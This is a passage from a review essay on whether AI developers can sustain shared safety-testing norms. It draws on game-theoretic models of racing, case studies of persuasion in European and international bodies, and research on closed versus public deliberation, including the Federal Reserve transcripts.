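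In an assurance problem, a forum can also help by making each laboratory more confident that its rival will hold. At a risk of 20 per cent, a laboratory that puts the chance of its rival holding at *q* expects to lose 50 × (1 − *q*) by holding and 10 × *q* + 40 × (1 − *q*) by dropping. These losses are equal at *q* = 0.5, so the laboratory needs to be at least 50 per cent confident that its rival will hold. If the loss from being left behind is 60 instead of 30, it needs to be 80 per cent confident. The developer that raised its estimate from 30 to 63 per cent after its rival signed a long testing contract would now hold if that loss were 30, but not if it were 60.

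In a prisoner's dilemma that laboratories play only once, confidence that a rival will keep the norm gives a laboratory no reason to keep it too. At a risk of 5 per cent, a laboratory gains by dropping the norm even if it is certain that its rival will keep it. A forum that has built trust without changing anyone's view of the risk or the payoffs may therefore have achieved very little.

### Which game are developers and states playing?

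Leading executives have described something close to an assurance problem, but their statements do not rule out a prisoner's dilemma. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such answers commit them to nothing, and an executive in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer that everyone paused. To distinguish the two cases, they would have to say whether they would be tempted to carry on alone once the others had stopped.

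Researchers disagree about whether the race between states is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance problem. Abraham, Kavner and Moon take the first view in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is a trust dilemma. They reason that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing for it would also raise the risks of a great-power war and of losing control of the AI.

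Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, show how both answers can be right under different conditions. In their model, two states each choose to pause or to race. A state that pauses and still wins causes no catastrophe, but a racing winner has a 15 per cent chance of causing one. The outcome depends on the harm from losing control, measured against a safe victory worth 1. For two evenly matched states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, in a winner-takes-all race, their formulas give thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race below the lower threshold and pause above the upper one. Between the two they face an assurance problem, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so sharing the benefits of AI more widely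 would make a pause easier to sustain.

When the states are unequal, the leader may pause because it expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. The worked example cannot show this outcome. A norm may therefore suit a developer with a comfortable lead and still fail because the company in third place has more to gain by breaking it.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that states are coming to see the cost as higher, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the government AI safety institutes created since 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but it does not show that any government puts the cost above 1.6 times the value of winning. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence.

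### Repeated play and verification

Real developers release one model after another, so each can respond to what its rivals did last time. Suppose the two laboratories face the same choice with every new model, at an accident risk of 5 per cent. A laboratory that drops the norm gains 5 once. If its rival then drops it for good, both lose 10 in every later round. Keeping the norm is then the better choice if each laboratory weights every round at least a third as much as the one before. If the rival takes two rounds to notice, the required weight rises to about 58 per cent. Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem, but slow detection makes this harder.

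*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes this problem in a more realistic race. The paper was prompted by Amodei's proposal, made the same month, to pace frontier development. In the model, two firms decide at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate below full speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing means advancing no faster than safety research does.

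Their results fall into three ranges, much like those of the worked example. At low risk the firms race, at medium risk either racing or pacing can be stable, and at high risk pacing is stable but a race in which both firms always go at full speed is not. The lower boundary is where the risk outweighs the extra profit growth that both firms get from racing together. The upper boundary is higher because it depends on what a firm gains by racing against a rival that is already racing. In one simulation in the middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival races on earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit flow, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. This small difference is enough to stop the leader from slowing down alone.

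The two models differ at low risk, however. Fudenberg and Koh's firms race because both earn more that way, whereas the laboratories in the worked example would both prefer to hold. When the firms can see and respond to each other's moves, and the risk has a low enough ceiling, they can pace permanently if and only if both earn more by pacing than by racing together, and the threat of a race then keeps them pacing.

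That threat fails if a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices, and developers often use new models internally before releasing them. In the middle range of risk, Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing survives only if the delay between developing a model and deploying it is short enough. Evaluators working inside each company could help rivals find out sooner. This transparency differs from the kind that raised the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model because here firms can use what they learn to enforce restraint.

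More transparency, even about firms' conduct, does not always help them stop racing. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops cannot start again, and that each firm suspects its rival may be of a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both stable. Faster detection can at first make stopping immediately unstable, because each firm prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop. Stopping immediately becomes stable again only when detection is faster still. A forum that improved monitoring only a little could therefore leave every member waiting for another to stop first.

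These models also treat the speed of safety research as given, as does *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which names investment in safety as an obvious extension. Developers could change that speed by sharing safety research in a forum. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, but racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

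### Outsiders and disagreement about the risk

For the forum's members, a company that never joins is a rival certain to drop the norm. In the worked example, a laboratory facing such a rival should keep the norm only if the accident risk is above 30 per cent. The loss of 30 applies only if the outsider is a close competitor, because a company two years behind can't take many customers by skipping a six-week test.

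Even without outsiders, assurance gets harder as more laboratories join the norm. Suppose a laboratory has five rivals, any one of which could leave it behind by dropping the norm. If the rivals decide independently, the laboratory has to be about 87 per cent confident in each to be 50 per cent confident that all five will keep the norm. Mergers would reduce the number of rivals, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can sometimes improve welfare, though antitrust law limits how far companies can merge.

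The worked example also assumes that both laboratories agree about the risk. If one puts it at 20 per cent and the other at 5, the second will drop the norm whatever the first does. The first knows this and drops the norm too, although it would have preferred to keep it. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that when companies disagree about how dangerous an AI system is, the cautious one has good reason to doubt that the other will reciprocate. A forum that persuades only its more cautious members may therefore change nobody's conduct, unless it persuades them that the risk is high enough to justify keeping the norm even if others drop it.

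Like the landlords in the survey, the laboratories may think they disagree when they do not. Each may put the risk at 20 per cent but believe that the other puts it at 5. Sharing their estimates frankly would correct this only if each believed the other. That condition is hard to meet, because a laboratory that privately puts the risk at 5 per cent gains if its rival keeps to the norm, and so has a reason to claim a higher figure. Experiments on talk among competitors test how far people believe such claims.

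A company's incentive to be careful also depends on who would suffer from an accident. In a repeated race described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), unsafe development moves a company forward by 1.5 steps a round and safe development by 1. The unsafe choice earns more in every round, but it adds to the risk that the company will lose all its earnings at the end. That risk falls only on the company that took it, so even a selfish company has a reason to be careful. In the worked example, each laboratory ignores the harm that its own accident would do to the other, and neither counts harm to the public. A norm that is stable among developers could therefore be much too lax for everyone else.

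### Whether competition can spread good practice

The argument often called the "race to the top" holds that safety can help a company compete, whereas the racing argument assumes that safety only slows it down. A developer that submits its models to outside testing may win over banks and hospitals that cannot tolerate failures, attract researchers who care about the work, and gain the trust of regulators. Its rivals then copy the practice to avoid looking careless, so the norm spreads without competitors having to agree on it or persuade each other.

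Askell and colleagues argue that a company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years should invest in safety out of self-interest. Customers who can judge how safe a product is will pay less for a dangerous one, and a company that sells one risks lawsuits, regulation and damage to its reputation. Askell and colleagues add that employees of technology companies have shown that they care about the social effects of what they build.

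In the worked example, even at an accident risk of 5 per cent, customers could turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem by taking business worth more than 5 away from a laboratory that dropped the norm alone. The laboratory would then no longer gain by dropping it alone. A race to the top requires more, because keeping the norm has to be worthwhile even when the rival drops it. Customers would have to reward the careful laboratory enough to cut its loss from being left behind from 30 to no more than 5.

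Experience in other industries only partly supports the argument. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market forces together already make safety failures expensive for the companies responsible. Drug companies therefore compete above a minimum safety standard that others helped to set. AI developers had few such rules when Askell and colleagues wrote, and still have few.

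Customers are also poor judges of a frontier model's safety. They can't inspect it, and even its developer may not understand why it behaves as it does. Many of the people whom an accident would harm are not customers at all, and the damage could exceed anything a company could pay. Competition should therefore improve reliability, which buyers notice every day, more than it encourages precautions against rare disasters or the testing of models that a company uses only internally. Competition can also weaken precautions. If a leading developer stops outside testing and keeps its customers, its rivals learn that the tests were not winning them business.

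Developers partly control how well buyers can compare them. If each publishes the results of its own tests in its own format, a hospital cannot tell which model is safer and will probably choose on price and performance. If developers agreed in a forum on a common test, and let outsiders run it and publish the scores, customers could reward good scores. Developers would still compete, but a company that cut its testing would have to explain a visibly worse score.

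## Case studies and surveys of states and officials

Formal models treat each company's aims as fixed. To learn whether talks can change such aims, researchers have studied people inside institutions, mostly diplomats and civil servants. Several case studies report that argument changed some people's minds, but the most careful survey suggests that officials mostly arrive with their views already formed.

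### Germany and Ukraine

In the 1990s the Council of Europe promoted quicker naturalisation of immigrants, tolerance of dual nationality and cultural rights for minorities. To find out why governments complied, Checkel interviewed 85 participants in the policy debates, twice where possible. He asked about their own reasons, then had them rank the same four descriptions of the exchanges that he had used in Strasbourg, from coercion to persuasion, and say whether the ranking had changed over time. He checked their answers against press coverage, law journals, campaigners' reports and confidential Council papers. He also traced how far each country's older ideas of nationality had become part of its laws and ministries, because he expected established ideas to block new ones.

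Germany had well-established ideas about citizenship. Its 1913 law based nationality on descent, and immigrants who wanted a German passport had to give up their old one. Checkel found that the Council's norms mattered mainly as a tool for people who already wanted change. Churches campaigned for dual citizenship, and activists in Berlin collected more than a million signatures with a leaflet that called Germany "an international exception". The leader of a Turkish immigrant group was thrilled to have "additional ammunition" when Checkel showed him a draft of the Council's treaty. Such groups put pressure on politicians, who then weighed the consequences of resisting. Chancellor Helmut Kohl was still warning against dual citizenship in late 1997. Only some younger Christian Democrats said that talking to immigrant groups had made them reconsider.

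Checkel thinks the election of September 1998, which brought a younger generation to power, explains Germany's relaxation of its law in 1999 better than delayed persuasion does. He adds that liberal states tend to relax such laws anyway, because employers and immigrant groups organise better than the wider public that opposes the change. He also considered whether Germany, a welfare state with high unemployment, had simply wanted fewer claimants, but foreigners living there already received many of the same benefits as citizens, and opponents of integration seldom used the argument.

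Ukraine had few established ideas about nationality and few experienced officials, because Moscow had made the major decisions. Petro Chaliy, who ran the president's citizenship department, had been an academic working on constitutional law and local government. From June 1993 a commission under Boris Tarasyuk, a deputy foreign minister, met repeatedly in private and took advice from Council of Europe staff, who discussed the issues with officials rather than lecturing them. Ukraine went on to adopt a civic definition of citizenship and a liberal law on minorities. When Checkel asked people to characterise these exchanges, most chose persuasion. Campaigns had little effect. Most of the organisations behind them were only four or five years old, and many consisted of one person.

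A rival explanation is that Ukraine, as a neighbour of Russia, had good reason to adopt European norms whatever they contained. Checkel replies that much of the learning took place in 1993 and early 1994, when Ukraine was still debating neutrality and had not yet made a strategic decision to move closer to the West. But the commission's formal task was to deal with Ukraine's admission to the Council of Europe, which weakens this reply because a government that wants to join an organisation has a reason to accept its rules.

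Ukraine's minorities also made up over a quarter of its population, which might have led it to a liberal policy without outside advice. Checkel points out that Croatia, Hungary and Latvia had minorities too and treated them in very different ways. The comparison shows that self-interest did not determine a single policy, but it does not show that persuasion led Ukraine to the one it chose.

Checkel calls the two cases "plausibility probes" rather than rigorous tests. He chose them because they differed in two of his conditions at once, fixed beliefs and public pressure.

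### Arguing and bargaining behind closed doors

A comparison of two committees in one organisation avoids some of these difficulties. The Council of Europe's nationality committee, described earlier, spent its first years mostly arguing. Checkel found that its sister committee on national minorities bargained throughout its five-year life, with members trading concessions from fixed positions. Both were closed committees of experts, and he attributes the contrast to politics. The war in Bosnia had made minorities an inflammatory subject, while nationality still seemed technical and dull. Governments may also have had more to lose over minorities, in which case the higher stakes would explain the bargaining just as well as public attention does.

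Lewis (2005), in *The Janus Face of Brussels*, studied Coreper, a much busier closed group made up of the ambassadors and deputy ambassadors whom EU members keep in Brussels to prepare ministers' decisions. They meet weekly and serve five years on average. They exclude experts from their home ministries, whom one official called "spies", and discuss the hardest questions at lunches where nobody takes notes. Ministers approve many of the group's agreements without discussion. Lewis interviewed participants and reconstructed the negotiation of a 1994 directive that let EU citizens vote and stand in local elections wherever in the Union they lived. Lewis (1998), in *The Institutional Problem-Solving Capacities of the Council*, had paired this case with the EU's response to the Helms-Burton Act, an American law on dealings with Cuba.

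Lewis's rival explanation is what he calls "diplomacy 101", in which negotiators treat one another considerately because they will need favours later. He set out four kinds of conduct that this would not explain:

- Delegations drop a demand that has failed to convince the others, even when they could use a veto.
- They keep to informal rules that nobody enforces.
- They help a colleague without expecting anything back.
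- The group rejects some demands as unacceptable whatever the formal voting rule allows.

Lewis reports that members of Coreper looked for consensus even when a majority could have outvoted the rest, and that most thought it bad form to push for a vote. Some argued another country's case to their own governments. When Austria wanted an exemption from the local elections directive, the others rejected its argument with exaggerated ferocity, which put pressure on the government in Vienna. Germany's ambassador joked that people at home called him the permanent traitor instead of the permanent representative. Lewis concludes that the ambassadors became loyal to Coreper while remaining loyal to their own governments.

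Lewis accepts that calculation can explain part of this, since members who follow the group's rules gain influence in it. Juncos and Pomorska (2006), in *Playing the Brussels game*, identify such strategic action as the main mechanism in the EU's foreign policy working groups. One of Lewis's interviews raises a problem for his first test. An ambassador told Lewis that he sometimes presented a position he knew was unrealistic, because his finance minister needed someone to present it, and dropped it when nobody supported him. An observer would have seen a delegate giving way after losing the argument, although nobody had persuaded him.

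### Beijing, Rome and Moscow

Johnston's *Social States* (2008) uses interviews and Chinese policy writings to study Chinese officials who dealt with arms control and regional security between 1980 and 2000. Its main case of persuasion is the ASEAN Regional Forum, a loose security dialogue among Asian and Pacific governments that began in 1994. Chinese officials at first feared that the other members would gang up on China. Within a few years, those who handled the forum were defending multilateral talks inside their own government. The forum could not reward or punish them. Even so, the Chinese government may have changed its view only because it found the forum harmless, or useful as a counterweight to American alliances.

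Johnston attributes China's decision to sign the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 to social influence. China had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than a thousand, so a ban would preserve China's disadvantage. He found no side payment large enough to explain the decision and argues that China signed to avoid blame for blocking a popular treaty. On this account, officials could advise signing without believing that testing was wrong.

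Nicole Deitelhoff studied the talks that created the International Criminal Court, using negotiating records and interviews. The states' initial draft in 1994 described a weak court that depended heavily on the UN Security Council. In Rome in 1998, 120 states voted for a much stronger court, and the United States and China were among the seven that voted against it. Deitelhoff argues that a group of small and middle-sized states, together with campaign organisations, created "islands of persuasion", which were workshops and working sessions where legal argument mattered more than power. A simple bargaining theory does not easily explain an outcome that the most powerful state opposed. But many governments had little to lose by agreeing, because they expected that their own citizens would never be tried there, and Britain moved towards the stronger court after a change of government in 1997.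 The final package in Rome also involved a lot of ordinary bargaining.

Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) uses Soviet records and participants' recollections to trace how scientists' private talks brought an American argument to Soviet leaders. The argument was that missile defences would speed up the arms race. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, dismissed it in June 1967, but in 1972 Moscow signed a treaty that strictly limited such defences. Scientists from both sides had discussed the argument at the Pugwash conferences and in a smaller Soviet-American study group. A strong rival explanation is that Moscow had a practical reason to want limits, because Soviet defences worked poorly and in 1969 the American Senate approved a system that might have worked better. Soviet leaders may have taken their reasoning from the scientists but acted because of the American programme.

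Evangelista adds that access mattered as much as the argument. The Soviet state was so centralised that scientists had few ways to reach the leadership, but one who did could have a large effect. In *Domestic Politics and Norm Diffusion in International Relations*, Risse likewise uses relations between state and society to explain how much outsiders influence a country's policy.

### Hooghe's surveys of the European Commission

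The European Commission should be the international body most likely to change its members' beliefs, because it employs its staff for whole careers, chooses them largely without interference from governments, and requires them to serve the Union's interest. Hooghe (2005), in *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization*, surveyed the Commission's most senior permanent officials in 1996 and again in 2002. She received replies from 105 of 204 officials in 1996 and 93 of 230 in 2002. She measured belief on a seven-point scale of support for supranationalism, the view that European institutions rather than member states should be the main pillars of the Union.

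On average, 65 per cent of the officials favoured handling a policy at European level, compared with 56 per cent of national elites and 53 per cent of the public. Hooghe then estimated how much of the officials' support for supranationalism was associated with time in the Commission and how much with earlier experience. The table gives some of her estimates in points on the seven-point scale. The standard errors in brackets show how uncertain each estimate is.

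| | All 198 replies | 78 who joined before the age of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Each year of service in the Commission | 0.014 (0.014) | 0.077 (0.032) |
| Having studied abroad | 0.136 (0.121) | 0.262 (0.193) |
| Each year in a national administration | −0.031 (0.019) | 0.070 (0.103) |
| Each step on a scale of how federal the home country is | 0.187 (0.042) | 0.077 (0.083) |

An official who started out neutral would need 71 years to become a mild supporter at 0.014 points a year. National background mattered far more. With other factors held at their averages, officials near the bottom of the federalism scale scored about 3.8 and those near the top about 5.7. Hooghe argues that people from federal countries are already used to several levels of government. Officials from countries that gained financially from the EU also tended to be more supportive, though that estimate is much less certain.

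The result is different for those who joined young. At 0.077 points a year, they would move one point in 13 years. Of the factors Hooghe tested, only party ideology had a larger effect on them.

Her figures suggest that even a powerful institution changes experienced adults slowly. They do not prove that the Commission has no influence on the rest, since the usual margin of error allows an effect of up to about 0.04 points a year, or about one point over a 24-year career.

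### Self-selection, memory and the wish to look principled

People who already believe in an organisation's norms are more likely to join it, and the organisation may pick them for that reason. Its members will then support its norms even if it has never changed anybody's mind. Hooghe points out that self-selection raises members' initial support but not how fast it grows afterwards, so she looked at length of service. A direct test would compare officials with rejected applicants and with people who never applied, but she had no such data. Also, if sceptics resign or aren't promoted, long-serving senior officials will look more committed than recent arrivals even though no individual has changed. This could explain part of her result for officials who joined young.

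The problem affects the case studies more seriously. Checkel, in *Building New Identities?*, acknowledges that many members of the nationality committee saw themselves as part of a European elite before it began work. The working party, where he found the most change, included several of the most Europeanised members. He therefore tried to compare each person's later views with their earlier ones, and reported only modest change. In the Ukrainian case, he describes Chaliy as liberal-minded and says that Chaliy gathered people open to European norms around him. Such a group may have needed little persuading. Lewis's four tests may distinguish principled from calculated conduct, but they cannot show whether an ambassador acquired his principles in Brussels or got the job because he had them.

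Relying on interviewees' memories is another difficulty. Checkel did his Ukrainian fieldwork in May 1994 and June 1997, so some interviewees were describing conversations from several years before. Lewis quotes interviews from 1996 to 2000, after ministers had adopted the local elections directive. Confidential minutes help because they were written at the time, but they record a delegate's change of position more reliably than the reasons for it. Hooghe avoided the problem by asking officials about their current views.

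Officials also have a reason to say that argument persuaded them, because it sounds better than saying they gave in or copied somebody. Checkel's main safeguard was the consistency test he set out in his reply to Moravcsik. Chaliy gave much the same account in his published articles as in his interviews. But the articles Checkel cites date from 1998, well after the decisions, and an official who wanted Ukraine to look like a willing learner would have given the same account in both. Asking people to describe the whole exchange, as well as their own part in it, was probably the better check. Hooghe relied on anonymity and uncontroversial questions, and she concedes that no method can reliably separate true answers from false ones.

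### Which conditions gained support

The best supported of Checkel's five conditions is that listeners have few contrary beliefs. It fits the difference between Ukraine and Germany, the younger German politicians, the delegate in Strasbourg who never changed position, and Hooghe's finding about officials who joined before 30.

The evidence on new and uncertain situations is mixed. Hooghe found that newcomers to the Commission did not change faster than established staff. A recently appointed Italian official told her that at first "most of the effort is in understanding" how the place worked. Her test concerns people new to a workplace, but Checkel's condition also covers issues that are new to everybody.

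Privacy seems to help but is neither necessary nor enough. The minorities committee met in private but still bargained for five years. The criminal court talks involved well over a hundred governments and many campaigners, yet Deitelhoff found persuasion in parts of them. The minorities committee lacked distance from a political fight, which meeting in private did not provide.

The evidence for the two remaining conditions, the persuader's authority and willingness to reason, comes mostly from participants' own accounts. Three people in Strasbourg independently named the same persuasive colleagues, which is stronger evidence than one person's account. But people tend to credit whoever convinced them with authority and good arguments, so this evidence is partly circular.

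Lewis adds frequent contact across many issues as a condition. Years of service in the Commission have a small effect, so contact alone cannot be sufficient.

### Delegates and company executives

None of these studies concerns people who answer to investors. Hooghe expects calculation to prevail over socialisation when a norm has large material consequences that people can estimate, and when a person's own choice affects the outcome. A chief executive who delays a model can estimate the lost sales, may hold much of their wealth in the company's shares, and makes the decision personally. Accepting a broad principle about responsible development has much smaller material consequences, so closed talks should change executives' views on principles more easily than their views on launch dates.

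Executives are also less insulated than the diplomats were. Coreper's members could settle a matter among themselves and agree on how to present it at home. Developers can meet privately and keep the discussion from investors, but investors will see a six-week delay in the launch schedule and then in revenue. A board can dismiss a chief executive who cannot justify the delay. Rivals could make a delay somewhat easier to justify by announcing it together, much as ambassadors helped colleagues persuade their capitals to accept agreements, though antitrust law restricts what competitors may coordinate.

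Hooghe's result for young recruits may apply to a developer's researchers, many of whom join early in their careers and spend every working day at the company. If they resemble her officials, their employer's norms should shape them more than any industry forum does.

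## Experiments and natural experiments on closed and open discussion

Checkel expects argument to persuade people more often in private. His case studies could not isolate that effect, because the committees he compared also differed in their subjects and members. Researchers can isolate it better when the audience for a discussion changes but the participants and their task stay the same. The US Federal Reserve went through such a change in 1993, and laboratory experimenters create similar changes on purpose.

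### The arguments for privacy and for publicity

The argument for privacy is that people need it to think aloud. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told a congressional committee in 1993 that members of his rate-setting committee tried out new ideas on one another, rejected many of them, and often changed their views as evidence emerged. He said that if they had to worry that half-formed ideas would soon be public, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". James Madison thought that if the convention that wrote the American constitution in 1787 had not met behind closed doors, delegates who had committed themselves in public would have felt that consistency required them to keep their positions.

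In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard (1955) tested part of this by asking students to judge the lengths of lines after hearing other people give wrong answers. Students who had first written down their own judgement and signed it were much less likely to follow the others than students who had written nothing. Commitment made people harder to move, as Madison supposed, but here it also protected them from error.

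The argument for publicity starts from Elster's "civilizing force of hypocrisy", the pressure to justify selfish demands by appeal to the common good. In a closed meeting, a developer could tell its rivals that it can't spare six weeks for testing. In public, it would have to explain why the testing is unnecessary, and outsiders could check the explanation. Economists add that people prepare better when others will judge their work (the discipline effect), but they also recognise that people who are unsure of their own expertise avoid standing out (the conformity effect).

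Elster saw drawbacks in both secrecy and publicity. He compared the Philadelphia convention with the French assembly of 1789, which debated in front of noisy galleries. He argued that secrecy encouraged bargaining, while publicity encouraged argument but also made speakers stubborn and fond of grand gestures.

Many of these findings are compatible. Publicity could improve the reasons people give while making them change position less often, and either effect could make the decision better or worse.

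### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets American interest rates. When full, it has seven governors and the presidents of 12 regional banks, and 12 of these 19 members vote at any one time. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that typed transcripts had survived. The Fed soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay and later extended the policy to future meetings. The members had not sought this change and few had seen it coming, so researchers treat it as a natural experiment.

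Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, used transcripts from 1989 to 1997 to show that official votes understated disagreement. Voting members spoke against Greenspan's proposed interest rate 11.8 per cent of the time, and non-voting members 19.3 per cent, but only 7.5 per cent of official votes were dissents. (Meade originally gave 28 and 34 per cent for the spoken disagreement, and corrected the figures after two economists pointed out an error.) She suggests that members may have let small differences pass, or feared that frequent dissents would weaken the institution. Some may have spoken up mainly to influence later meetings. So members who went along with a decision, even in private, had not necessarily come to agree with it.

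Meade and Stasavage (2004), in *Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent*, compared what members said before and after the change and found that they became more reluctant to voice dissent, both on interest rates and on the "bias", the committee's indication of which way it might move next. An independent count is useful because Meade's correction concerns the same years and the same kind of data. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, collected 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008, and counted a disagreement whenever a member's preferred rate differed from the chair's by at least a quarter of a percentage point. Governors disagreed 29 per cent of the time before the change. Afterwards, disagreement fell by about 10 percentage points for governors and by 2 to 4 for regional presidents, although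 a before-and-after comparison cannot fully allow for changes in the economy.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, studied how members spoke as well as how often they disagreed. They counted words, questions and numbers, and used software that groups related words into topics to estimate how much each member said about each topic. Their main comparison covers the 19 members serving at the time of the change, from four years before it to four years after.

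They also compared members with different amounts of experience. Newcomers still have a reputation to make, so the prospect of publication should affect them most. Comparing newcomers with veterans at the same meeting controls for anything that affected everybody, such as a recession.

The table shows the changes as percentages of the average before November 1993. The "newcomers" columns show how much more a member changed than a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed. "Unclear" marks estimates that could easily be due to chance.

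| | Economic discussion: all members | Economic discussion: newcomers | Policy discussion: all members | Policy discussion: newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | +9.5 | Unclear | +29.9 | Unclear |
| Separate statements | Unclear | Unclear | −15.7 | −33.7 |
| Questions | Unclear | Unclear | −29.4 | −52.1 |
| Numbers mentioned | +53.2 | +48.1 | +44.6 | +77.8 |

Members prepare for the economic discussion over several weeks. In that discussion, newcomers cited more data and raised a wider range of topics than their colleagues, which fits the discipline effect. The policy discussion is less scripted and opens with the chairman's view. There, newcomers made fewer and longer speeches, asked fewer questions and kept to fewer topics, which fits conformity. These differences almost disappeared when Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis as though the change had come in October 1990.

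Their evidence on dissent is weaker. Newcomers became 3.5 per cent more likely than veterans to voice no dissent, but this figure comes from a measure that predicts dissent from the topics a member mentions. With Meade and Stasavage's direct record of dissent, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The average fall in short statements may also be partly due to editing, because the Fed lightly edited the transcripts after 1993 and may have removed some interjections.

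Newcomers spoke less freely but seem to have had more influence. After the change, the topics they raised at one meeting became better predictors of what Greenspan talked about at the next, by 2 to 12 per cent depending on the measure. Hansen and colleagues infer that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity. But Greenspan could take up a newcomer's topic without adopting the newcomer's opinion, and Hansen and colleagues do not claim that interest rate decisions improved.

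Iaryczower and colleagues address that question with a model that estimates how often each member recommended the right direction for rates. On their estimates, publication raised the overall chance of a correct recommendation, though members did better in recessions and worse in booms. They improved overall mainly because they suppressed their personal leanings towards high or low rates to look competent and unbiased. This is close to Elster's mechanism, since members behaved more impartially because they wanted to appear impartial. However, the conclusion depends heavily on the model, which assumes that some members always know the true state of the economy and the rest want outsiders to think that they do too. By contrast, in a laboratory study, *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Fehrler and Hughes (2018) found that committees pooled their information less well when outsiders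 could see who had said what.

Publication also made regional presidents more responsive to local conditions. In the published meetings, presidents from regions with high unemployment favoured lower rates, a pattern not clear before 1993. AI executives answer to investors as well as to a wider public. Publishing their discussions might push them to defend their own companies more firmly, even if it also made them give better reasons.

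Some of the debate may have moved into private conversations. Greenspan used to visit governors one by one in the week before a meeting, and those who settled their differences with him then would have had less to say on the record. Hansen and colleagues think this does not explain their results, which became stronger when they left the governors out. But Iaryczower and colleagues found that disagreement fell most among the governors, who worked in the same buildings as the chairman, as we would expect if they were settling differences privately. Fed policy also discourages the whole committee from meeting informally. A developers' forum that had to publish its minutes would not be bound by such a policy, and could hold its real discussion privately before the meeting.

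The Bank of England adopted a compromise between closed and open discussion. Its rate-setting committee debates freely on the first day of a meeting, and members read prepared explanations of their positions on the second. In August 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, with an eight-year delay. Developers could similarly discuss a proposed test in private and then each publish a reasoned position on it. That would keep some of the pressure to prepare without putting every tentative remark on record.

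The Fed studies are a limited test of Checkel's claim because they compare secrecy with publication after five years, a much milder form of openness than debating in front of an audience. They also measure only what members said and recommended, so they cannot show whether fewer members privately changed their minds.

### Business lobbyists in public and in private

Business lobbyists work for private interests, unlike central bankers, who have a legal duty to serve the public. If publicity civilises anyone, the effect should be visible in lobbyists. The theory predicts that they will appeal to the common good in public and to their own interests in private. *Deliberation behind closed doors* (Naurin, 2007) tested this by studying business lobbyists in Brussels and Stockholm. Sweden has a long tradition of opening official correspondence to the public, while lobbyists writing to the European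 Commission could expect more confidentiality.

His article *Backstage behaviour* reports that the results fit negotiation theory better. According to that theory, openness hinders problem-solving and drives the two sides further apart. But he adds that lobbyists did more than bargain behind closed doors, and that theories of deliberation are needed to explain their behaviour.

This is probably because officials have to justify their decisions to others. If a lobbyist tells an official only that a rule would cost the company money, the official has no argument to give a minister. Lobbyists therefore have to explain how others would benefit, even in a confidential letter. If so, a private listener who must justify decisions to others can have much of the effect that Elster expects from a public audience.

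Who attends a meeting may therefore matter as much as whether it is open. Six developers meeting alone might all accept "this would be expensive for us" as a good reason to shorten a test, but they would find it harder to offer that reason to a regulator or to a hospital that uses the models. However, Naurin's evidence concerns the arguments lobbyists made and does not show how often those arguments changed an official's mind.

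### Talk before a social dilemma

Psychologists and economists call the prisoner's dilemma, and similar games with more players, social dilemmas. Experimenters typically give each participant some money to keep or contribute to the group, and let only some groups talk before choosing. The participants cannot make binding agreements and often choose in secret. If they played once and cared only about their own winnings, talking should make no difference.

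People cooperate much more in social dilemma experiments when they can discuss the game. David Sally's *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995) combined experiments from 1958 to 1992. Discussion raised the rate of cooperation by more than 45 percentage points in games played once, and by about 40 points in repeated games. Balliet's *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010) combined 45 results and found an average effect of 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who had talked was more cooperative than about 84 per cent of those who had not. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. Discussion also helped more in larger groups.

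A much bigger analysis, *Institutions and cooperation*, draws on six decades of research and 229,528 participants. It supports the main result, because communication and sanctions raised cooperation more than any other feature tested. It found no consistent effect of group size on cooperation itself.

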